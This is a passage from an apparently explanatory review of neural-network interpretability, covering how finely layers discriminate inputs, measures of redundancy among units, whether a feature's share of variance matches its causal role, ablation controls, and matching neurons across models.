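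The bias appeared early in training. After 50,000 steps, the peaks were as far as 15° from vertical and horizontal, but they later moved closer. The measured bias was generally highest around 100,000 steps and had fallen by step 400,000. The linear model would predict a fall, but clear peaks remained when the network's accuracy had nearly stopped improving. The flat profile may therefore have little relevance to networks that people train in practice.

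### Sharper discrimination at category boundaries

Discrimination can depend on categories as well as on how common a value is. People can tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than two versions of "ba", even when the physical difference is the same in both pairs. Psychologists call this categorical perception.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, explain why a classifier should show the same effect. Well inside a category, a small change in the input doesn't affect the right answer, so precision there is of little use. Near a boundary, the same change can make a different category more likely. They express this as a cost to minimise:

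cost = ½ × average of (F_cat / J)

Here J is the layer's Fisher information, and F_cat measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change with the input.

If a series of images gradually turns a dog into a cat, and the probability P of "cat" follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve along the series, then F_cat is proportional to P(1 − P). This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where P is 50%, and 0.0099 where P is 99%, about 25 times lower. If all the images are equally common and the total of √J is fixed, the loss is lowest when √J is proportional to the cube root of F_cat. The layer should therefore discriminate about 2.9 times more finely at the boundary than where P is 99%.

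Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the idea with gradual series of this kind, using networks trained on handwritten digits, on cats and dogs, and on ImageNet. They measured the cosine distance between the activations for neighbouring images, which depends on the angle between the two lists of activations. This is easier to calculate than Fisher information, but it misses changes that scale all the activations equally. After training, neighbouring images were further apart near the category boundaries, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.

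The frequency rule alone would predict the opposite, because images halfway between a dog and a cat are rare in training photographs. Researchers therefore need to know where the category boundaries are before attributing a peak to frequency. In the experiment with 60 groups of stripes, the boundaries were evenly spaced, 3° apart, so they can't explain why the network favoured particular parts of the range.

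### Character counts and numbers in language models

In a language model, the property could be a quantity mentioned in the text or a position in a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to track how many characters each token adds.

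They found that the model represents the running count along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. A family of sparse features divides this curve into sections. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location. As with months and years, the number of features would overstate how many dimensions the running count occupies.

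Within a given radius, a curve can space neighbouring values further apart than a straight line can. If the counts from 1 to 80 are evenly spaced along a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are about 0.025 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are about 0.079 apart, roughly three times as far. A full circle would put a count of 80 next to a count of 1, but a curve that also moves through a third dimension can keep them apart.

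To choose a line break, the model needs an estimate of the space left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads (components of the attention blocks) "twist" the count curves to produce this estimate. The model then arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. For example, if one axis were the space left and another were the length of the next word, the boundary would be the line where the two are equal.

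They confirmed their account by intervening on the model's internal processing. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting. These results are stronger evidence than a curve in the activations alone, because they show that the model uses the count.

Nasr and colleagues (2019), cited by Jeon and colleagues, found units in artificial neural networks that respond to particular numbers of items. These units follow Weber–Fechner scaling, in which the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to the number. Equal ratios, rather than equal differences, are therefore equally easy to detect, so telling 10 from 11 is as easy as telling 100 from 110. Under the information-maximising law, this would be the best layout if a number's frequency were inversely proportional to its size.

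A language model may not place written numbers on one smooth scale. If it represents a year's decade and final digit separately, as the dictionary entries that Bhalla and colleagues found might suggest, going from 1998 to 1999 changes only the digit part, while going from 1999 to 2000 changes both. Discrimination between neighboring years would then peak at the start of each decade, even if those years were no more common than others. The representations of 1990 and 2000 would also be closer together than a ten-year gap suggests. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* makes the general point that Fisher information describes only small changes, so researchers also need to compare values that are far apart.

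### Common errors

Choosing the wrong noise model can reverse which of two inputs appears to have the higher Fisher information. Suppose a unit has an activation of 50 and a slope of 5 at one angle, and an activation of 2 and a slope of 2 at another. With a noise variance of 1, the Fisher information is 25 at the first angle and 4 at the second. With Poisson noise, it is 0.5 at the first and 2 at the second. Researchers should therefore check whether a peak appears under more than one plausible noise model.

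Adding up the Fisher information of individual units can also mislead if their noise is correlated. If two units each change by 1 per step and have a noise variance of 1, their combined Fisher information is 2 when the noise is independent. With a noise correlation of 0.8, it is about 1.1 if both activations rise and 10 if one rises while the other falls. Henderson and Serences first ignored such correlations, then repeated the analysis with them included, using the main directions of variation in each layer, and found a similar pattern.

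Changing one property of an input can also change others. In the colour system that Benjamin and colleagues used for hue, pure yellow looks much brighter than pure blue, so changing the hue can also change the brightness. They averaged over different brightness settings, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In photographs, edges at some angles may also have higher contrast or finer detail. Henderson and Serences rotated each test photograph by a random amount before filtering it, which broke the link between angle and these other properties.

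Even so, the choice of images affected their results. The first few layers showed little or no bias with filtered photographs, but when the images were fine stripes, many units in the first layer responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal ones. Units in the first layers take input from very small areas of the image, so they may not have detected the broader edges in the filtered photographs.

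√J also depends on the scale on which researchers measure the property. If thresholds grow in proportion to a number, √J falls on a linear scale as the number rises, but is constant on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios. The law that √J is proportional to p holds on either scale, as long as researchers use the same scale for p, because changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor at each point. Laws with other exponents don't hold on both scales.

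A layer's activations can change in ways that later layers ignore. For example, a one-degree turn might change two units by 3 and 4 at one angle, and by 4 and 0 at another. The activations move by 5 at the first angle and 4 at the second, so the layer seems to discriminate more finely at the first. But if later layers use only the first unit, the changes that matter are 3 and 4, and the second angle has the larger one. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement in later layers and at the output. They can also shift the activations directly from those for one angle to those for the next and measure how much the network's output changes.

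## Measuring redundancy

Most of the 40 dog units in the first example were redundant, because they carried only five independent properties. Researchers use the word "redundant" for three different things:

- A unit can copy another unit.
- A unit can be predictable from a combination of other units, even if it doesn't closely resemble any one of them.
- A unit can be removable, meaning that performance on a given task is just as good without it.

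These can give very different answers for the same layer. Suppose that ear shape, coat length, size and background brightness vary independently across a set of dog photographs, each with a variance of 1. A layer has six units:

| Unit | Activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ear shape |
| 2 | Ear shape |
| 3 | Coat length |
| 4 | Size |
| 5 | (Ear shape + coat length + size)/√3 |
| 6 | Background brightness |

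Units 1 and 2 are copies of each other, so one of the six units is redundant in that sense. We can also calculate unit 5 exactly from units 1, 3 and 4, although it isn't a copy of any other unit and its correlation with each of units 1 to 4 is only 0.58. Two of the six units therefore add no information. If the task is to tell apart two breeds that differ only in ear shape, unit 1 is enough, and we can remove the other five.

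### Finding copies

The usual test for whether one unit duplicates another is the correlation between their activations over many inputs. A correlation of −1 indicates duplication as much as a correlation of 1 does, because a later layer can reverse the sign.

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, applied this test to two early language models, BERT and XLNet. Each has 9,984 neurons by their count, which covers the 768 outputs of each of 13 layers. Their procedure had four steps:

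1. Run about 44,000 tokens of text through the model and record every neuron's activations.
2. Calculate the correlation r between every pair of neurons and turn it into a distance, 1 − |r|.
3. Merge the closest neurons into clusters, then merge the closest clusters, until the average distance between clusters exceeds a threshold.
4. Keep one random neuron from each cluster and discard the rest.

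They then trained simple classifiers on the remaining neurons for a range of language tasks. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without reducing average accuracy.

This doesn't mean that 85% of BERT's neurons were copies, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, and a neuron with that correlation predicts 9% of the variation in another. Many of the discarded neurons probably carried information of their own that the tasks didn't require. At a stricter threshold of 0.3 (a correlation of 0.7), about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. The models' design may partly explain this, since each layer adds to the numbers it receives and so tends to preserve them.

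Another approach is to count highly correlated pairs of neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports 907,352 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 in the language model Phi-2, but only 21,644 in Llama-2-7B, which is larger. Such counts can exaggerate differences between models, because a group of n neurons that all correlate with each other contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. One group of about 1,350 neurons could account for all the pairs in Phi-2, and one group of about 210 for all the pairs in Llama-2-7B. The 42-fold difference in pairs could therefore reflect only a sixfold difference in the number of correlated neurons.

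### Predicting units from other units

Regression can find redundancy that correlations between pairs miss. For each unit, researchers look for the weighted sum of the other units that best predicts its activation. The score is

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors)/(variance of the unit)

An R² of 1 means that the other units predict a given unit perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help at all. Researchers should calculate the score on inputs they didn't use to fit the regression weights. Otherwise, a layer with more units than there are inputs can seem perfectly predictable by chance.

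In the dog layer, every unit except background brightness has an R² of 1. We can't remove all five, though, because they predict one another. Once we remove units 2 and 5, none of the remaining units is predictable from the others. The number of predictable units therefore overstates how many are redundant, and a better measure is the size of the smallest group of units that can reproduce the whole layer.

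In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) measured redundancy in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. They chose random groups of neurons, set the rest of the layer to zero and measured the network's errors without retraining it. They also used regression to predict the whole layer's activations from each group.

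Once a group was large enough, it could reproduce the layer almost perfectly and classify nearly all the training images correctly. Doimo and colleagues call such a group a clone. The required size depended on the task:

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons in a clone | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | About 50 | 2 |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR10) | 512 | About 100 | 12 |
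| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR100) | 1,024 | About 200 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the activations, even if they lie on a curved surface. It is much lower than the number of neurons in a clone, so even a clone contains some repetition. The CIFAR10 layer is wide enough for about five clones.

The remaining differences between a clone and the full layer were almost uncorrelated across neurons, as if each neuron had its own random noise. Larger groups also made fewer errors on new images. Doimo and colleagues compared each group's error with that of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of 20 separately trained networks. The gap shrank as 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the group, so four times as many neurons halved it. Averaging independent estimates of the same quantity gives the same pattern.

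Clones appeared only when the researchers used weight decay and trained the network until it made no errors on its training images. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet still misclassified about 8% of its training images, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. It had no clones, and a group of 4,096 neurons couldn't reproduce the full layer.

### The participation ratio

The effective number of dimensions summarises a layer's redundancy in one figure. A common measure is the *participation ratio*. To calculate it, researchers find the layer's principal components and the variance λ along each one, then combine the variances:

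PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Suppose a layer has four units that vary independently, with variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1. The variances add up to 10 and their squares add up to 34, so PR is 10²/34, or about 2.9. PR would be 4 if all four variances were equal and 1 if only one unit varied. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore interprets PR as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same PR.

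One of the alternative formulas for effective features, 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, gives the same answer if the shares are shares of variance. Another measure, effective rank, uses the entropy of these shares and gives 3.3 for the same four units. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can differ most when many directions have small variances, because effective rank gives those directions more weight.

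The four units vary independently, so none is redundant. Their PR is 2.9 instead of 4 only because their variances are unequal. Rescaling every unit to a variance of 1 before calculating PR removes this effect. The units in the dog layer already have equal variances, but their PR is about 3.4, slightly less than the number of independent dimensions, which is four, because repeating ear shape makes the variance uneven across directions.

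A few extreme units can make a layer look almost one-dimensional. If one direction has a variance of 10,000 and 1,000 others have a variance of 1 each, PR is only 1.2. This is a practical problem in language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance, while models without such activations need hundreds.

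*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces each λ with a neuron's total squared activation. It finds about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of a language model with 2 billion parameters. This version measures how evenly activity is spread across neurons. It can't detect copies, because eight identical neurons would count as eight dimensions.

### Removing units until performance drops

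In a removal test, researchers choose a task and the largest loss of performance they will accept, then remove units until the loss exceeds that limit. Removing units at random shows how widely the useful information is spread. Choosing the best units to keep shows how few could be enough for the task.

Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the best neurons to keep. Depending on the task, between 10 and 750 of the 9,984 neurons were enough for a classifier to reach 97% of its full performance. Ten were enough for BERT to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, while dividing sentences into phrases took 750. But the discarded neurons included irrelevant ones as well as repeated ones. For tasks about whole sentences, they had also trained the model further on the task before choosing neurons, which could have concentrated the relevant information in a few of them.

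Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, removed random neurons instead. They define redundancy as

1 − (smallest number of neurons that is enough)/(number of neurons in the layer)

They tested the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, training a new linear classifier on each random group. If "enough" means keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the results are:

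| Task | Categories | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 90% |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 90% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 20% |

The same layer is therefore 90% redundant for one task and 20% redundant for another. The damage from removing neurons can also be uneven. When Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, most of the lost accuracy came from a few categories, so average accuracy could hide the loss of a small concept.

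How much harm removing a unit does can also depend on which other units have been removed. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that rely heavily on the most important neurons in the previous layer. When half of all the MLP neurons were removed, removing these dependent neurons first did no extra harm. When 70% were removed, taking the dependent neurons first gave a perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, of 1,221 instead of 629. Both versions were badly damaged, since the intact model's perplexity was 6.2, but losing the dependent neurons clearly did more harm at 70% than at half.

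### Averaging out noise and surviving damage

How much precision a network gains by averaging repeated units depends on whether their noise is independent. If n copies each have a noise variance of σ² and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With independent noise, averaging eight copies reduces the variance to 12.5% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging eight copies reduces it to about 21%, and no number of copies can bring it below 10%. If the differences Doimo and colleagues measured had not been almost uncorrelated, adding more neurons would soon have stopped helping.

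Repetition can also protect a network from damage. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help it choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The neurons are in six different layers. To see how well they could replace one another, Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers and then removed different combinations of the six. They measured the effect as KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predictions don't change and grows as they move further from the original:

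| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The ones in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The ones in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

If researchers had tested only one neuron at a time, they would have concluded that none of the six mattered. The neuron in layer 14 preserves most of the behaviour by itself and the others contribute less, so the six aren't exact copies. Some groups lack such backups. In one group that helps the model copy words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

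Attention heads seem to show a similar difference. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured redundant information, which either head in a pair provides alone, and synergistic information, which only both together provide. For example, if two units are randomly on or off, neither alone reveals whether they match, but together they do.

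In models including Gemma 3 (2025), attention heads were relatively redundant in the early and late layers and relatively synergistic in the middle layers. Adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy on math problems less than adding it to random heads or the most synergistic ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the general pattern as a gradual decline for redundant codes and a sharp collapse for synergistic ones.

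These measurements are fairly coarse. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured only the overall size of each head's output at each token, so two heads could look redundant even if their outputs pointed in different directions. They also ranked the heads within each model, which shows how redundant heads are relative to each other but not how much redundancy the model has.

### How dropout encourages repetition

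Dropout can encourage a network to repeat features. Suppose that it switches off a random half of the units at each training step and doubles the activations of the rest, so that the average stays the same. If one unit carries a feature with a strength of 1, the next layer receives either 0 or 2, and the average squared error is 1. If five units carry the feature and the next layer averages them, the error is only 0.2. In general, if dropout switches off a fraction q of the units, the error with n copies is

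q / ((1 − q) × n)

Training with dropout can reduce the loss by spreading an important feature over several units, which may be why Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features when they used it.

The evidence from wider networks is less clear. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, expecting higher rates to increase redundancy, but the rate made almost no difference. Doimo and colleagues found clones in networks trained without dropout. Wide layers may already have enough spare units to repeat features, so dropout changes little. This would also fit the results of Bereska and colleagues, who found the largest effect in narrow networks.

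### Choosing a measure

Two of the findings above about ResNet50 are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Nanda and colleagues found that a random 20% of the neurons in its last hidden layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, while Doimo and colleagues found no clones in a version with four times as many neurons. Telling ten categories apart takes only a small part of the information in the layer, but a clone has to reproduce nearly all of it. Nanda and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each group of neurons, whereas Doimo and colleagues kept the network's original output weights when they measured its errors.

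Counting dimensions makes the most sense for correcting a concept's share for repetition, because it also catches units that combine the information in others. Correlation is more useful for finding individual copies, such as several dog detectors in a census that all respond to the same photographs. The only direct test of whether a network can be shrunk is to remove units and measure performance on the intended task. *Skip-It?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for whole layers and warns that a small change in the representation can still cause a large change in performance.

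The choice of classifier also affects what a removal test measures. A new classifier trained on the remaining units shows whether they still contain the necessary information, even if the original network couldn't use it. Keeping the original weights shows whether the network itself still works without the removed units.

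## Testing whether a larger share means a larger role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives examples of information that brains and language models carry but don't use. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and a probe's accuracy in detecting a property doesn't necessarily show how much the model relies on it.

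The opposite mistake is possible too, because a feature with a small share can be essential.

### Equal roles, unequal shares

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features at once and gave every feature the same role. In the simplest experiment, the input is a list of zeros and ones, and the network has one output for each of two features:

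- The easy feature is the value of a single input.
- The hard feature is whether an odd number of four other inputs are ones.

The two features are independent, each is present in half of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. After training, the network identified both features perfectly in new examples.

Lampinen and colleagues then examined the 64-unit last hidden layer. They regressed the layer's activations on each feature and took the R² as that feature's share of the variance. According to their 2025 follow-up, *Representation Biases*, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Most individual units responded to the easy feature. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one, so assigning each unit to its strongest feature would give the hard feature very few units.

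The network can still compute both features equally well because an output can multiply a weak signal by large weights. With shares of 50% and 5%, the easy feature moves the activations about 3.2 times (√10) as far as the hard one. Weights 3.2 times as large along the hard feature's direction would make up the difference. Since the network has only two outputs, at most two of the layer's 64 dimensions can affect its answers.

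To check that the network uses both signals, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along each feature's direction. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test example without changing its answers about the other feature, except when the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as its smaller share would suggest.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature first, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

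The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can compute "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different activation patterns, and the regression on the final answer misses some of them. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs.

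Rare features also had smaller shares, even when the network computed them perfectly. This is partly because a feature that is present in a fraction p of examples and moves the activations by a distance d contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. That is 0.25d² for a feature present in half of the examples and 0.09d² for one present in 10%, so the rarer feature would have just over a third of the other's share even if both moved the activations equally far.

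These biases vary between networks. In one layer of simple image classifiers, colour, the easiest property to learn, had the largest share, but ResNets favoured shape, which was the slowest to learn. In some small networks trained with dropout, the hard feature had a slightly larger share than the easy one. This variation makes it difficult to correct a map for these biases without knowing what the network computes.

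A larger share can still have consequences. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, with both features equally predictive of the right label. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. They also cite a study of ImageNet networks by Fel and colleagues (2024), which found that simpler features tended to be more important to the networks' decisions. A larger share can therefore accompany a larger role, but a map alone can't show whether it does.

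SAEs may add to the problem because their training penalises squared errors, which favours features with high variance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a language model that had to choose the name that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The 20 dictionary entries that contributed most to the model's activations explained 95% of the variance, but the 15 entries most selective for names explained only 30.7%.

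### What this means for comparisons with brains

Researchers often compare a network with a brain using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They measure how far apart each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists of distances. A feature with a large share dominates these distances.

For example, suppose that one network computes both an easy and a hard feature, and that the easy one moves its activations three times as far. Two other networks compute only one feature each. These are the squared distances between pairs of inputs:

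| The two inputs differ in | Network with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The easy feature | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Both features | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The first network computes both features equally well, but if the four kinds of pair are equally common, it has a correlation of 0.99 with the easy-only network and 0.11 with the hard-only one.

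Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Some networks that computed the same two hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. A network could therefore match a brain well because both represent the same simple features, even if their harder computations differ. *Representation Biases* suggests this might help explain why very different networks predict brain activity about equally well.

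Comparisons between brains have a related problem. Researchers often use one person's brain activity to predict another's, and treat the accuracy as the best any model could achieve, a limit they call the noise ceiling. But if two brains compute the same hard feature in incompatible ways, part of what looks like noise is an important signal, and a model could reach the ceiling without being able to compute that feature.

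It isn't clear how far this applies to real brains, which may learn by different rules and have to save energy. The most direct check would be to intervene on the brain. This is usually infeasible, whereas researchers can change any unit in an artificial network.

### The ablation test

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature. The first three are that a layer carries information about it, that a given kind of decoder can recover it, and that researchers have identified its direction. A map of shares can support these at most. The fifth level, that the network's behaviour depends on the feature, requires an intervention such as ablation:

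1. Choose the units or directions assigned to a concept, using one part of the data.
2. Switch them off and measure the loss of accuracy on that concept and on others, using new inputs.
3. Repeat this with random sets of equally many units from the same layers, with similar average activity.
4. Subtract the average loss from the random sets.

Suppose that, in the example from the first section, switching off the 40 dog units lowers accuracy on dogs by 12 percentage points, while switching off 40 matched units lowers it by 3. The other 9 points are specific to the dog units. The same test on the ten cat units might give these results:

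| | Units | Loss from assigned units | Loss from matched units | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 40 | 12 points | 3 points | 9 points |
| Cats | 10 | 12 points | 1 point | 11 points |

Dogs have four times the share of units, but the cat units have a slightly larger specific effect.

The random sets also show how much the result could vary by chance. With 20 matched sets, the dog units would have a 1 in 21 chance of causing the largest loss if they were no different from the others. If removing the dog units also lowered performance on every other category by 9 points more than removing matched units did, the dog units would be important, but not for dogs in particular.

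*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) made this comparison for words with two meanings. Switching off the GPT-2 neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences using that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences using the other. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets similar conditions for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing them must affect those sentences more than removing random features does, leave well-formed sentences almost unchanged, and produce a larger difference between the two kinds of sentence.

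Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a full version of the test in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They studied models that classify speakers as healthy or cognitively impaired, using audio or a transcript of the speaker describing a picture. They selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between healthy and impaired speakers, then compared each set with 20 random sets.

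Only seven of the 24 selected sets passed, so a difference in activity often didn't identify neurons with an unusually large effect. But some effects were very large. Switching off one set reversed 88% of a model's correct judgments of healthy speakers, compared with 16% for random sets. Six of the eight strongest sets also passed when the comparison neurons had similar activity. In a separate task, switching off the four strongest sets did not change the model's judgments of the speaker's gender.

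Information about impairment was spread much more widely across neurons than this control over the decision. New classifiers trained on random neurons were nearly as accurate as those trained on the selected ones. A map based on decodable information would therefore not have shown the selected neurons' special role in the decision.

Zhao and colleagues also found that removing these neurons mostly pushed the model towards one answer, without greatly reducing its ability to tell healthy and impaired speakers apart. The 12-point loss on dogs could also have occurred because the network became less likely to answer "dog" for any image. In that case, it would also mistake fewer cats for dogs, so researchers should measure both kinds of error.

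### Early results on selective units

An influential early study seemed to show that selective units have no special importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in three image classifiers was for one category:

selectivity = (highest category average − average for other categories) / (highest category average + average for other categories)

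A unit with an average activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Researchers switched off each unit and measured the change in the network's loss on all test images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and this change was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mainly in early layers. Selective units in an ImageNet network also mattered no more than others.

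One reason is that an average can hide damage to a single category, as in the removal tests on ResNet50. In a classifier with 100 equally common categories, losing 20 points on dogs lowers average accuracy by only 0.2 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at each category separately and found that some units were important for particular categories. Random directions in the same layer were less specialised. Units and random directions differed only slightly in their importance for overall accuracy, which fits the earlier result.

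*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes several other studies with conflicting results. In one, selective units seemed no more important than others when researchers removed them one at a time, but seemed to help when researchers removed many together. Redundancy among the units could explain this. More recently, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found that in models with up to 345 million parameters, groups of neurons selective for one meaning of a word affected predictions 3 to 5 times as much as matched groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, they affected predictions only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Selective units can therefore matter more than others, but researchers have to test this for each concept and network.

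Ablation also can't show whether selectivity helps a network learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. A network trained without selective units might have found another solution.

### How the test can mislead

Other components can compensate for the ones removed. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied attention heads in Pythia 1B with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing five heads that attend to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the effects added up. The first group seems unnecessary, or even harmful, only while the second is working.

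Redundant copies can also make a feature look less important than it is. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language-model unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Switching off the unit's output barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the feature's direction from the whole layer, which removed it from every unit that carried it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. If a concept has many similar units, researchers should therefore test the effect of removing its direction as well as its individual units.

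Ablation can also cause errors by putting the network into a state that doesn't normally occur. If a unit's activation is always between 5 and 7, setting it to 0 gives the next layer an input outside the usual range. The resulting errors may have little to do with the information the unit carried. Setting the unit to its average of 6 would be safer. But if a unit is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. A result is more convincing if it holds with both methods.

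Removing too many units can make the comparison less informative. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of a model's units most associated with grammar had 5.5 times the effect of removing random units. At 5% of units, the ratio was only 1.2, because removing that many random units also did severe damage. Xu found a similar problem in early layers, where random attention heads could be so important, and vary so much in their effects, that they were a poor baseline.

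Severe damage can also produce a false positive, because a network that can barely process its input will fail on dogs along with everything else. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends removing different amounts of the network and comparing ablations that reduce overall performance equally.

A test can succeed even if researchers have missed some of the features the network uses for a task. They usually choose what to test from an existing map, so they may never test features with small shares. *Representation Biases* adds that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others, making that feature look like the only cause. Researchers can look for missing features by listing what the network can do, removing all the known features, and checking which abilities remain.

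### A checklist for maps of shares

1. Repeat the map on an untrained network. As Heap and colleagues found, SAE scores can be similar for trained and random networks. A stricter control is to train the same network on shuffled labels. Göring and colleagues found that several measures of how much training changes a network's representations barely distinguished real from shuffled labels, even though networks can't learn a useful rule from shuffled ones.
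2. Train the network again from different random starting weights. If dogs and cats get 40 and 10 units in the first run but 22 and 19 in the second, the original ratio of 4 to 1 was partly chance. Compare the shares themselves, because two networks can compute the same hard feature with very different patterns of activation.
3. Use a second data set, without choosing the units again. Three of the four strongest sets in Zhao and colleagues' study also passed on recordings from a separate project.
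4. Run the ablation test, and report the losses from the assigned and matched units, both on the concept and on others. If a concept has a large share but little specific effect, remove its whole direction to check whether redundant copies are hiding its role.

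## How the layout changes with model size and further training

A map of shares describes one network at one point in its training. To see how the layout depends on size, researchers have to compare networks, but they can't match units by number. Unit 17 in one network usually doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another that started from different random weights.

Dravid and colleagues get around this by pairing up neurons that behave alike:

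1. Run the same inputs through two separately trained networks. They used about 10 million tokens of text for language models and 50,000 generated images for vision models.
2. Line up the activations. Two language models may split a text into different tokens, so the researchers cut it only where both models do and average each neuron's activations within each piece.
3. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other.
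4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

For example, suppose network A and network B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A1 pairs with B1, and A3 pairs with B3. A2 has no partner, because its closest match is B1, which is closer to A1. The rule has no minimum correlation, so A3 has a partner with a correlation of only 0.4, even though A2's best correlation is 0.6. Dravid and colleagues call the matched neurons *Rosetta Neurons*.

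### More shared neurons, but a smaller fraction

To see how the number of Rosetta Neurons changes with size, Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size from different families. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had up to about 30 billion parameters. For vision, the researchers matched image generators with models that analyse images, up to about 5 billion parameters. In both cases the number of Rosetta Neurons, R, followed a power law:

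R = c × N^α

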